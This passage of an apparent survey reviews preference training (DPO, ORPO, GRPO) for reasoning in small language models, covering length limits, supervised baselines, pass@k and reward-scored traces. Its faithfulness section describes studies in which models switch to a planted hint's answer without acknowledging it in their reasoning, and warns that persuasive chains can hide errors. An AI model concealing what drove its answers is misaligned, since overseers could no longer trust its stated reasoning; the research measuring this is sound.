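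Extra length can also cause failures. Ubukata (2026), in *D-CoT*, describes a Qwen3-8B solution to a finance problem that reached the correct answer but kept recalculating and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. Ubukata aimed to train the model to reason in a more disciplined order. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote both responses for 5,181 pairs, and removing those that resembled test questions left 5,079. The prompts described practical emergencies, such as failing computer systems or supply shortages. Preferred responses used tags to separate establishing facts, exploring alternatives and calculating. Rejected responses were fluent but contained a deliberate flaw, such as proposing creative solutions before establishing the facts.

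Ubukata trained on these pairs with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines SFT and preference training in one loss and needs no reference policy:

loss = SFT loss on w − λ · log sigmoid(log odds(w) − log odds(l)), where odds(y) = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. As before, w and l are the preferred and rejected outputs. If p is 0.8 for the preferred output and 0.6 for the rejected one, their odds are 4 and 1.5. With λ = 0.1, the value in this experiment, the SFT term pushes the preferred output's probability up about seven times as strongly as the comparison does. A gain from ORPO may therefore come mostly from imitating the preferred outputs. When Lahlou and colleagues tried ORPO on their corrupted steps, accuracy was 55.4%, the same as after SFT alone and 3.5 points lower than after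 DPO.

D-CoT training raised accuracy from 55.7% to 64.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question, and from 43.0% to 52.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions with four options each. The prompt was the same before and after training. The average GPQA response shrank from 5,875 to 2,772 tokens.

Much of the GPQA gain came from the trained model finishing more of its answers within the token limit. Ubukata cut responses off at 8,196 tokens, and the original model gave no usable answer to 31% of the questions, compared with 4% after training. If each missing answer is given a quarter of a point, the average for a random guess, the scores become 50.8% before training and 53.9% after, and the gain falls from 9.8 points to 3.1. On MMLU-Pro, the limit was 2,048 tokens and the original model's responses averaged 1,742, so unfinished answers probably explain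 part of that gain too.

The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues allowed very long solutions, averaging over 20,000 tokens on AIME, which left enough room for the extra checking to improve accuracy. Ubukata started with a model that already wrote long chains and tested it under length limits that it often exceeded. A preference for longer reasoning suits a model that stops too early, but a model that often runs past its limit is better served by a preference for disciplined reasoning.

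There is some evidence that the benefit of length is limited even without tight caps. Yang and colleagues selected three sets of 1,000 pairs in which the preferred solution was longer by an average of 621, 1,525 or 4,758 tokens. The set with the smallest difference gave the best overall result, but most of its lead came from AIME. The three sets' average scores on the other four benchmarks were within a point of one another. No one in these experiments trained the same starting model both towards longer solutions and towards shorter ones, then compared the results at several token limits. That comparison would separate the effect of the chains from the effect of the cap.

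### Teacher-written and self-sampled solutions

The solutions in most of these pairs came from a larger model, often called the teacher. These tend to be better than the small model's own, but they may contain reasoning it would almost never produce. Training on them also steers it away from the teacher's mistakes instead of its own. Alternatively, the small model, or student, can write the solutions, with outside feedback used only to compare them.

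*CoTD-PO* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a mixture of the two. GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought for each of 8,000 prompts per round, and an 8-billion-parameter student wrote eight responses based on that chain. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored the responses. The student then learned to imitate the chain through SFT and to give higher-scoring responses a higher probability. The method compares all eight responses at once, so there is no fixed number of pairs.

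Using GPT-4o's reasoning and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses, Niu and colleagues raised the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.9% to 53.8%. The win rate reached only 34.3% when GPT-4o also wrote the responses, and 46.7% when Llama wrote both the reasoning and the responses. Who wrote the responses therefore mattered more than who wrote the reasoning. However, these figures are win rates, not answer accuracies. The method also does not check the reasoning, and the researchers note that arithmetic errors in it could go undetected.

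Other researchers have applied preference training to reasoning that the student wrote itself. In *Self-Refine Instruction-Tuning for Aligning Reasoning in Language Models* (2024), a small model answers each question twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer with reasoning. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a tree search, in which the model proposes several next steps, evaluates them and continues from the best ones. Training on the preferences between steps from this search improved three models by an average of 4.3% across seven datasets. Their performance came close to that of the full search, which takes about 57 times as long to produce an answer.

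*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of where DPO fits into a full training process. It describes training Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-Mini in three stages, using solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote about eight for each question. The first two stages were SFT on the correct solutions. The third was the preference stage, which Xu and colleagues call "Rollout DPO" (a rollout is a sampled solution). It also used the incorrect solutions, which developers normally throw away, as the rejected half of each pair. The paper does not give the number of pairs.

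| Accuracy after each stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.8% | 10.0% | 36.9% |
| First SFT stage, on the full set of solutions | 82.9% | 30.0% | 42.6% |
| Second SFT stage, on selected harder problems | 89.3% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| DPO | 93.6% | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 94.6% | 57.5% | 52.0% |

DPO added 6.7 points on AIME, 4.3 on MATH-500 and 0.7 on GPQA. The two SFT stages together had added 33.3, 17.5 and 11.4. DPO accounted for about a fifth of the total improvement on MATH-500 up to that point and very little of the improvement on GPQA. Its gains amount to two more correct answers on AIME, about 21 on MATH-500 and one on GPQA.

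The MATH-500 gain is also uncertain. A month earlier, the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gave the model's score after the DPO stage as 90.4%, not 93.6%, but gave the same AIME and GPQA scores. From a starting score of 89.3%, the gain would be only 1.1 points.

### Would more supervised training do as well?

A gain in accuracy after DPO could come from the comparison between preferred and rejected solutions, or from further training on the preferred ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a control model trained with SFT on the same preferred solutions.

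The corrupted-step experiment comes close to this. The preferred steps in DPO were steps the model had already seen three times during SFT, and only the scrambled digits were new. SFT had added 0.8 points on GSM8K, and DPO added another 3.5. When Lahlou and colleagues reduced the number of passes through the SFT data, accuracy on AQuA improved, which suggests that the model had already begun to overfit and that more SFT would not have produced the same gain. *Chain of Preference Optimization* also reports a substantial advantage over SFT on solutions from the same kind of search. Pang and colleagues found a similar result on a 70-billion-parameter model, where DPO with a likelihood term clearly beat SFT on the preferred solutions.

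Yang and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They tested their model every 300 steps during SFT, and its accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off after about 1,200 steps. It rose again under DPO, but only by 0.6 points, or three problems. The DPO stage also introduced short solutions from another model, so the two stages did not use quite the same data.

More SFT can improve accuracy even after an earlier SFT stage has plateaued. Xu and colleagues continued their first SFT stage until accuracy on a validation set stopped improving. They then ran a second stage on harder problems from the same data, and AIME accuracy rose by another 13.3 points, twice as much as DPO added later. This stage also presented the solutions one at a time instead of packing several together, which taught the model when to stop. A well-chosen third SFT stage might have produced some of the DPO gain, but the published results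 do not include one.

In their work on hard negatives, Lu and colleagues compared two kinds of DPO but also omitted the control of continuing SFT on the preferred solutions. This control matters most for ORPO, because its loss includes SFT. Ubukata mentions preliminary experiments in which SFT alone damaged the model's general performance, but gives no figures.

### How much the results vary

Accuracy differences of one or two points can arise by chance. Scores vary slightly when the same model is retrained with a different random seed, which changes things such as the order of the data, or when new answers are sampled from the same trained model. Using different test questions would also change the score.

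Lu and colleagues measured the variation between training runs by training each model three times on hard negatives and five times on random pairs. The standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.7 points. Hard negatives raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points, so this variation is unlikely to explain the gains. Random pairs lowered accuracy on MATH by 0.8 to 1.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7. Each loss would be unconvincing alone, but accuracy fell for all three models.

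Xu and colleagues averaged three evaluation runs of each model, which reduces the variation from sampling answers but does not show how the results would change if they repeated the training. The average is still based on the same 30 AIME questions. For a model that solves about half of the problems at this level, that number of questions gives a standard error of roughly 9 points, which is larger than the DPO gain.

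The settings used to generate answers can affect accuracy as much as the training does. Yang and colleagues tested Bespoke-Stratos-7B, another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, at three sampling temperatures. Its MATH-500 accuracy before DPO ranged from 70.2% to 84.0%. DPO raised accuracy by 3.2 points at the lowest temperature and 1.2 points at the middle one, but lowered it by 1.2 points at the highest, which they used for their main results.

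Yang and colleagues' best-known result has a similar weakness. DPO raised the MATH-500 accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a public model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, from 87.4% to 91.2%. But Xu and colleagues measured 91.4% for the same model without DPO, using a slightly lower temperature and averaging three runs. The gain is therefore no larger than the difference between the two groups' measurements of the starting model. On AIME, the same DPO training lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 43.3%, or from 17 correct answers to 13. Yang and colleagues point out that the small number of questions exaggerates this loss, but the same is true of their AIME gains with other models.

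### New solutions or more reliable ones

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and training raises that to 50%. A user who asks once is far more likely to get the right answer, but the original model could already solve the problem. Sampling 64 solutions from it would have given a 96% chance of at least one correct answer.

Preference training can make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, or it can teach the model to solve new ones. Researchers distinguish these effects with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large k measures the share of problems the model can solve given many attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, the model has become more reliable without learning to solve new problems.

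*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applies this measure to models trained with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better than their base models at small k but worse at large k. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Training made successful solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems that the models could solve in many attempts. Distillation, meaning SFT on a stronger model's solutions, did add new ways of reasoning.

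It is still an open question whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when the problems follow a curriculum. The earlier finding concerns verifiable rewards, so it applies only indirectly to preference pairs. It is most relevant when the student writes both solutions and an answer check chooses between them, because the training signal is then almost the same. A correct solution can enter such a pair only if the student has already produced it. The KL-penalised objective suggests a similar dependence on the starting model, because its optimal policy rescales the probabilities of the reference policy.

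Teacher-written pairs could introduce solutions that the student would not have generated. But DPO transfers them less directly than SFT, because the DPO loss can fall without the preferred solution becoming more likely.

The results for Phi-4-Mini do not isolate the effect of DPO on pass@k. Xu and colleagues plotted pass@k on AIME for the original model, the model after DPO and the model after reinforcement learning. They did not include the model just before DPO. The curve after DPO was much higher than the original one, but by then the model had also been through two stages of SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which the researchers credit with extending its abilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised pass@k by about another 7 points on average, with no sign of the narrowing that appeared in the other models.

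## Training the reasoning through a score on the response alone

Requests for travel plans or letters have no known answer to check responses against, so researchers score the responses with a reward model. To train small models to reason before responding, they have each model write a reasoning trace, z, which the user need not see, and then a response, y. The reward model receives the prompt and the response but not the trace.

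### How the score reaches the trace

The policy writes the trace and the response as one sequence, so the log-probability of an output is a sum:

log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z)

The reward r(x, y) depends on the trace z only through its effect on the response y. GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so the trace tokens get the same advantage as the response tokens. In DPO, each output in a preference pair contains a trace and a response, and the margin includes the log-probabilities of both parts. Both methods tend to make a trace more likely when the response after it scores well.

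Suppose a user asks for a dinner menu for six guests, one of whom is allergic to nuts. In one output, the trace includes a line about the allergy and the menu avoids nuts. In another, the trace contains a plan for three courses but no mention of the allergy, and the menu ends with almond cake. If the first menu scores higher, training reinforces the whole first output, including the line about the allergy. Over many requests, traces list the requirements more often if the responses that follow such lists tend to score higher.

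A single score on the response cannot show whether the plan or its execution was good, just as it cannot show which steps of a mathematics solution were correct. It also does not directly reward a reasoning trace for being true, complete or readable.

### Starting from a thinking prompt

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for general requests in *Thinking LLMs*. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write its thoughts before responding. A generic prompt left the content of the thoughts open, while a specific one asked for a draft response and an evaluation of it. The model wrote eight outputs for each request, and a judge model scored only the responses. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on the outputs with the best and worst responses, thoughts included. They repeated this for up to four rounds, each with 5,000 new requests and outputs from the latest model.

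They hid the thoughts from the judge partly because they knew of no judge that could evaluate them. Their final goal was also better responses, so they scored the responses directly instead of relying on a separate measure of good thinking that might not match that goal.

For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way without thoughts. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for response length. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the responses during training.

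| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 24.9% | 37.6% | 41.1% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| Generic thinking prompt | 17.3% | 32.8% | 43.0% | 47.0% | 50.2% |
| Specific thinking prompt | 16.4% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 52.5% | 50.8% |

Before training, asking for thoughts lowered the win rate by about 8 points. The model's developers had already trained it heavily to answer directly, and nobody had trained it to write useful thoughts. The thinking versions overtook the direct version in the second round of training.

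The advantage was less consistent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests that an AI judge also scores. The model using the specific thinking prompt scored 37.3%, compared with 33.0% for the best direct model. But this was the most favourable of four set-ups, which differed in the judge, the training requests or the thinking prompt. In two of the other three, the best thinking model scored below the best direct one.

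The likelihood term that helped Pang and colleagues in mathematics made no clear difference here. After one round in one set-up, the win rate was 31.6% with the term and 32.0% without it.

Training also did little to improve performance on mathematics. On GSM8K, the thinking model started at 77.1% and ended at about 78% with the generic prompt and 70.6% with the specific one. The direct model went from 79.2% to 77.6%, but it also wrote out its working in its response.

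Wu and colleagues then added an instruction to output only the number. The direct model's accuracy fell from 69.7% before training to 51.3% after. With the generic thinking prompt, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 21.4% or 10.2%, depending on the training requests. Under this instruction, the thinking model can calculate only in its thoughts, so its accuracy may have fallen because training had turned those thoughts into plans and moved the arithmetic to the response. Only 2.2% of the training requests concerned mathematics, so training provided little incentive to calculate in the thoughts.

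### Matched runs with and without thinking

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the idea more widely, in 40 training runs with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They call the method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). They used both the base version of each model, which had only learned to predict text, and the instruct version, which its developers had also trained to follow requests.

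Most runs began with a warm start, which was SFT on about 6,000 outputs from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each output contained a plan followed by a response. The preference stage used about 7,500 real chat requests and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Every thinking run had a matched run without thinking, whose warm start used the same responses with the plans removed.

The table shows the average of three chat benchmarks, all scored by AI judges: AlpacaEval, a newer version of Arena-Hard, and WildBench. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, so the averages are not percentages.

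| Starting model | Warm start, no thinking | Warm start, thinking | GRPO, no thinking | GRPO, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

After GRPO, thinking was ahead by 3 to 8 points. Part of this lead came from the warm start. In the two base models, the lead was 4.4 and 6.8 points before GRPO and shrank to 3.3 and 3.7. In the instruct models, it grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points for Llama and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen.

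The runs without a warm start give cleaner evidence that the preference stage can create the advantage from thinking by itself. Prompting the base models to think made them slightly worse at first, but after GRPO the thinking versions scored higher by 5.8 points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen.

Thinking also gave higher scores in seven of the eight warm-started comparisons that used DPO or PPO, and tied in the eighth. GRPO gave the best results overall, about 5 points above DPO averaged across the study's seven benchmarks. This gap is consistent with the advantage of fresh samples that Lanchantin and colleagues measured, since the DPO runs took all their pairs from the model before DPO training.

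When the reward model scored the trace and the response together, the Llama-3.1-8B run's average over the seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. The reward model had been trained on ordinary replies, so it probably scored plans inaccurately. The researchers also prompted the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before responding, without training it to do so. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 42.0% to 21.8%, a bigger drop than the one in *Thinking LLMs*.

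Bhaskar and colleagues also checked the AI judges against people. Human evaluators ranked responses to 50 WildBench requests without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B to the version without thinking in 62% of comparisons, and to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 60%. With 50 requests, the standard error is about 7 points, so these results are consistent with the AI judges' preferences but would be weak evidence on their own.

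### From linear outlines to constraints and revisions

To find out how GRPO had changed the traces, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini the traces that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote for WildBench requests before and after this stage. GPT-4.1-mini listed each trace's features and identified those that consistently differed. It then compared how strongly the two versions showed each feature across all 1,024 requests.

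After the warm start, the model often began with an outline of sections and subsections, then worked through it in order with a checklist. After GRPO, it tended to list the request's constraints and subtopics first and group related ideas before planning the details. It also revised earlier parts of the plan. When asked for a series of tweets, for example, it noted the requirements, planned the order, checked the plan against the requirements and listed corrections before writing.

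The training did not reward these habits directly. They plausibly spread because they led to responses that met more of the user's requirements, as in the menu example. Some may have been present before training, and the study does not separate new habits from ones that only became more frequent.

In the run that started from the Llama base model without a warm start, the traces and responses both grew longer during training. In the warm-started version of the same model, the final traces averaged about 260 tokens and the average chat score was 35.4. The score fell to 27.2 when the researchers ended the traces before 128 tokens, and rose to 37.5 when they prompted the model to continue past 512 tokens. The responses depended on the traces to some extent, although part of the fall may come from interrupting a plan halfway through.

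### Mathematics and logic under a chat reward

The chat gains did not carry over to mathematics. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy for the same runs. The study does not report scores for the untrained base models.

| Starting model | Original | Warm start, no thinking | Warm start, thinking | GRPO, no thinking | GRPO, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 13.0% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 19.4% |
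| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 60.8% | 63.0% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.2% | 28.8% | 40.6% | 50.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.6% | 54.0% | 62.6% | 65.8% | 65.0% |

The improvement in mathematical ability that Bhaskar and colleagues describe is relative to the warm-started models. With thinking, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 12.0 points in the warm start and regained only 2.4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct returned to its original score. The gain for the Llama base model, from 18.8% to 19.4%, is a difference of three problems.

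GRPO raised the score more in every run without thinking than in the matching run with thinking, and three of the four models ended with a higher score without thinking. This may be because a model without a separate trace writes its working in the response, where the reward model can score it. The researchers point instead to the reward model's training data, which was mainly general chat.

The results were no better on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. Llama's accuracy fell from 13.3% for the original instruct model to 10.8% for the final thinking version, and Qwen's fell from 10.3% to 7.4%. The warm start caused most of Llama's drop and about half of Qwen's.

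Adding mathematics problems with an answer check improved performance on mathematics. The researchers trained the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B on equal amounts of chat and mathematics, scoring chat with the reward model and mathematics with the answer check. The model scored 24.0% on MATH-500, close to the 24.7% it reached when trained on mathematics alone. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 39.0%, compared with 52.3% after training on chat alone. Each run had 120 updates, so the mixed run trained on only half as much chat as the chat-only run. A model can thus learn to use its trace for mathematics under this method, but the chat reward alone did little to teach it.

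### Preference training on models that already reason at length

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied a similar reward to models that could already solve most AIME problems. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on solutions of up to 32,000 tokens from DeepSeek-R1 and its successor. They then ran several stages of reinforcement learning, starting with preference training, which used GRPO for about 800 updates with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and no KL penalty.

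In thinking mode, the reward model scored only the final summary, which begins after a marker that ends the reasoning. If an output reached the 12,000-token limit without that marker, the reward model scored the whole unfinished text. These texts usually received low scores because the reward model had not been trained on unfinished reasoning. The researchers also heavily penalised outputs that mixed other languages into a reply to an English prompt. This penalty covered both the reasoning and the summary, so the reasoning did receive some direct feedback.

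The table shows scores before and after this stage, with a 14-billion-parameter model for comparison. The AIME figures are averages over 64 attempts per question. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and IFEval tests whether replies follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | 8B, after SFT | 8B, after preference stage | 14B, after SFT | 14B, after preference stage |
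|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.6% | 86.1% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8% | 75.0% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.5% | 66.8% | 68.3% | 71.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7% | 67.2% | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 70.0% | 90.1% | 76.9% | 93.1% |
| IFEval | 70.8% | 50.1% | 69.8% | 56.2% |

Mathematics and programming improved even though Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the training requests. They excluded mathematics because the reward model's scores were less reliable there than checking the answers. In an early experiment, leaving mathematics requests in lowered AIME 2025 performance by about 2%. The gains seem to have come from a more efficient way of reasoning that the model learned on other subjects.

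The evidence for greater efficiency comes mainly from programming. On LiveCodeBench, the 8-billion-parameter model used far fewer reasoning tokens after the preference stage and became more accurate at every level of difficulty. The evidence for mathematics is less direct. After SFT, small and medium-sized models often ran too long, leaving 15 to 20% of AIME solutions unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. Shorter reasoning would let a model finish more of them, as in Ubukata's experiment. But the AIME scores in the table were measured with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the study does not report how many solutions remained unfinished at that limit.

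The mathematical gains are also small. On AIME 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points, or about two-thirds of one question out of 30. A later stage of training with answer checks added 6.7 points to the same model. Preference training may have contributed to that gain, since mathematics training started from a higher accuracy and needed fewer updates when it followed the preference stage.

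The fall of about 20 points on IFEval resembles one in RLMT, where the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 72.3% to 57.1% during GRPO. Both groups blame the reward model at least in part. A reward model can score a fuller, better-written reply higher even if it breaks a word limit, and may not penalise a forbidden comma. Wang and colleagues repaired the drop with a further stage that rewarded following checkable instructions. In a larger successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), that stage came first, and the later preference stage, which used a different kind of reward model, had a negligible effect on instruction following.

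The 8-billion-parameter model in the table can answer with or without a reasoning trace, depending on a tag in the user's message. Wang and colleagues compared preference training with thinking on every request, on none, or on half of each batch. The even split gave the best overall results, even though the chat, mathematics and programming tests all used thinking. The researchers suggest that what the model learned in one mode transferred to the other.

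That advantage may apply only to models with two modes. A separate 8-billion-parameter model that always thinks gained about as much from thinking-only training, reaching 86.4% on AIME 2024 and 75.1% on AIME 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* changed the recommendation and uses only thinking mode for preference training, because mixing the modes hurt instruction following.

### Why reasoning grew in one study and shrank in the other

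RLMT lengthened the traces and Nemotron-Cascade shortened them, though both scored only the response. The RLMT models started with short plans or none, so they could add useful content such as a list of constraints. The Nemotron-Cascade models had already learned from traces of up to 32,000 tokens and tended to repeat themselves, so they could cut a lot without losing anything useful.

The length limits reinforced this difference. RLMT allowed 4,096 tokens for each output, including the trace, and traces averaged about 260 tokens, so few can have come close to the limit. Nemotron-Cascade allowed 12,000 tokens, but many traces in its SFT data were much longer.

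Penalising outputs that hit the token limit encouraged shorter reasoning. Suppose a model writes eight outputs. Six finish and score 2, and two run out of tokens and score −2. The mean is 1, so the finished outputs have an advantage of 1 and the unfinished ones −3. GRPO then lowers the probability of every token in the unfinished traces, including the repeated checks that used up the tokens. Nemotron-Cascade also gave every token in a batch equal weight, so an unfinished output of 12,000 tokens counted three times as much as a 4,000-token output with an advantage of the same size.

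The reward models may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer outputs but their 72-billion-parameter one did not, and RLMT used an 8-billion-parameter one. Neither study varied the starting model, the limit and the treatment of unfinished outputs separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a newer small model that fits the same pattern as Nemotron-Cascade. The model still produced repetitive reasoning after SFT, but preference training on responses with and without thinking made its reasoning shorter and more stable and improved its performance.

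The results in *Thinking LLMs* are harder to explain. The starting model's thoughts were already short, yet over four rounds they shrank from 815 to 314 characters with the generic prompt and from 2,125 to 1,494 with the specific one. Wu and colleagues did penalise length, but only in the response:

adjusted score = N(score) − ρ · N(response length)

N subtracts the mean of the eight outputs and divides by their standard deviation, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty kept responses from growing, and a response of fixed length may need less planning than the responses in RLMT, which grew longer. The researchers also used outputs that did not separate thoughts from response as rejected examples. This would have counted against any output that kept drafting and never reached a response, a failure they saw in some trained models.

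Rewarding the text after the trace can even eliminate the trace. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces preferences with a reward based on the probability of a known reference answer given the trace. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, the reasoning regained its length during training. On open-ended requests and proofs, the models matched SFT only by no longer writing a chain of thought.

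## Validity and faithfulness of the trained reasoning

Most of the experiments so far scored final answers or whole responses, so higher scores do not show that a model's reasoning has become sounder or that the model relies on it. Training can even raise accuracy while making the written reasoning worse.

In the pencil problem, where three $4 boxes with $2 off cost $10, Solution A did better on step validity. Solution B got the right answer through an invalid step, subtracting $2 from 12 pencils. Solution B could still be faithful, because its text would accurately describe the model's calculation if the model really did subtract dollars from pencils.

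Persuasiveness is how convincing the steps look to a reader. Solution B would be more persuasive if it read "The order comes to 12, and the discount of 2 brings the total to 10." Leaving out "pencils" hides the mistake without correcting it. Wang, Yu and colleagues warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) that well-structured reasoning makes false content harder for users to spot. Preference training can act on persuasiveness directly, because people and AI judges compare texts and cannot see how the model reached its answer. None of the experiments below measured how often a chain of thought convinced readers of something false.

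### How researchers measure reasoning

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. Researchers use it to compare reasoning with a source passage or a reference solution. It can check thousands of steps with little computation, but it may reject valid reasoning that uses different steps. For example, if three boxes of pencils cost $4 each with $2 off the third, a reference solution might multiply 3 by 4 and subtract 2 to get $10. Adding $8 for the first two boxes and $2 for the third is also valid, but it does not match the reference.

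AI judges can follow an unfamiliar method, but they may reward persuasive writing, and they often disagree with one another. Like entailment models, they are given only the finished text, so they cannot tell whether the model worked out the 10 or recalled it. To test faithfulness, researchers have to alter the model's input or reasoning, or examine its internals.

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, an AI judge checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. This test can detect when a model leaves out the hint's influence, but it does not show whether the reasoning is faithful when there is no hint.

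Measured acknowledgement rates also depend heavily on the details of the test. Among the 10,276 answers that hints had changed, one classifier detected an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% and another in 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while Chen, Benton and colleagues had found 39% in 2025 with less explicit hints of the same six types. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so a user who never sees the trace would miss most of them.

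Other tests damage the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or deleting a step. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed that text, or it may have noticed the mistake or filled the gap from knowledge stored in its parameters. A model can also need the chain as a whole but hardly any individual sentence in it. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model, by deleting one sentence at a time. It solved 96% of GSM8K problems with step-by-step reasoning and 2% without it, yet deleting a single step changed the answer only about 1% of the time.

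Researchers can also train a classifier to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity, as Boppana and colleagues did. If the classifier can identify the answer early in the reasoning, the model may not have needed the later steps to reach it. However, this shows only that the information is present, not that the model is using it. A classifier can also miss an answer that is present. In their study, simple classifiers that read one token at a time performed near chance, while classifiers that combined information from many tokens succeeded.

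### A comparison of DPO and GRPO

*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compares how GRPO and DPO affect faithfulness. The study used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, plus one with 14 billion as a larger comparison. Brief SFT on about 80 examples taught the models to put their working and answer inside separate tags.

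For DPO, the researchers made three passes through about 1,200 ready-made preference pairs for GSM8K problems. For GRPO, they made one pass through a similar number of GSM8K problems. The model wrote four solutions to each problem and received rewards for correct or nearly correct formatting, the right answer and consistent use of numbers. The table shows accuracy on 200 test questions when the model always chose its most likely next token.

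| Parameters | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 billion | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14 billion | 74.0% | 75.5% |

An entailment model then estimated whether each solution logically implied the reference solution. An AI judge with 27 billion parameters rated the coherence and correctness of the reasoning. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the next table gives them for the smallest and largest models.

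| Score | DPO, 1.5 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion | DPO, 14 billion | GRPO, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.313 | 0.476 | 0.314 | 0.491 |
| AI judge | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.576 | 0.748 |

GRPO also led on both scores at 7 billion parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO has more potential for faithful reasoning in larger models, while DPO improves more steadily with size.

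The results do not support a conclusion about faithfulness, because none of the study's measures tests whether a model's answer depended on its steps. The entailment score is doubtful even as a measure of validity. The smallest GRPO model scored 0.476 but got three-quarters of its answers wrong, while the largest DPO model scored 0.314 and got about three-quarters right. A measure of sound reasoning should not rank them in that order. The score may instead reflect wording or format.

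The study also leaves out the models' scores before training, which were probably much higher. In the hard-negative experiments by Lu and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5 started at 71.9% on GSM8K, more than twice the accuracy of either trained model here. Before Bhaskar and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 74.6% of the harder MATH-500 problems, compared with 43.5% of these grade-school problems after DPO. Something in the training or testing therefore seems to have lowered accuracy.

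There are several possible causes. Mohammadi and colleagues stored the models' parameters at reduced precision to save memory, and they introduced the tags with very few examples. If a correct answer outside the tags counted as wrong, the scores partly measure formatting, which GRPO rewarded explicitly and DPO did not. The researchers also used the same learning rate for every model size. They blame unsuitable settings for the poor results at 3 billion parameters, where both methods did worse than at 1.5 billion.

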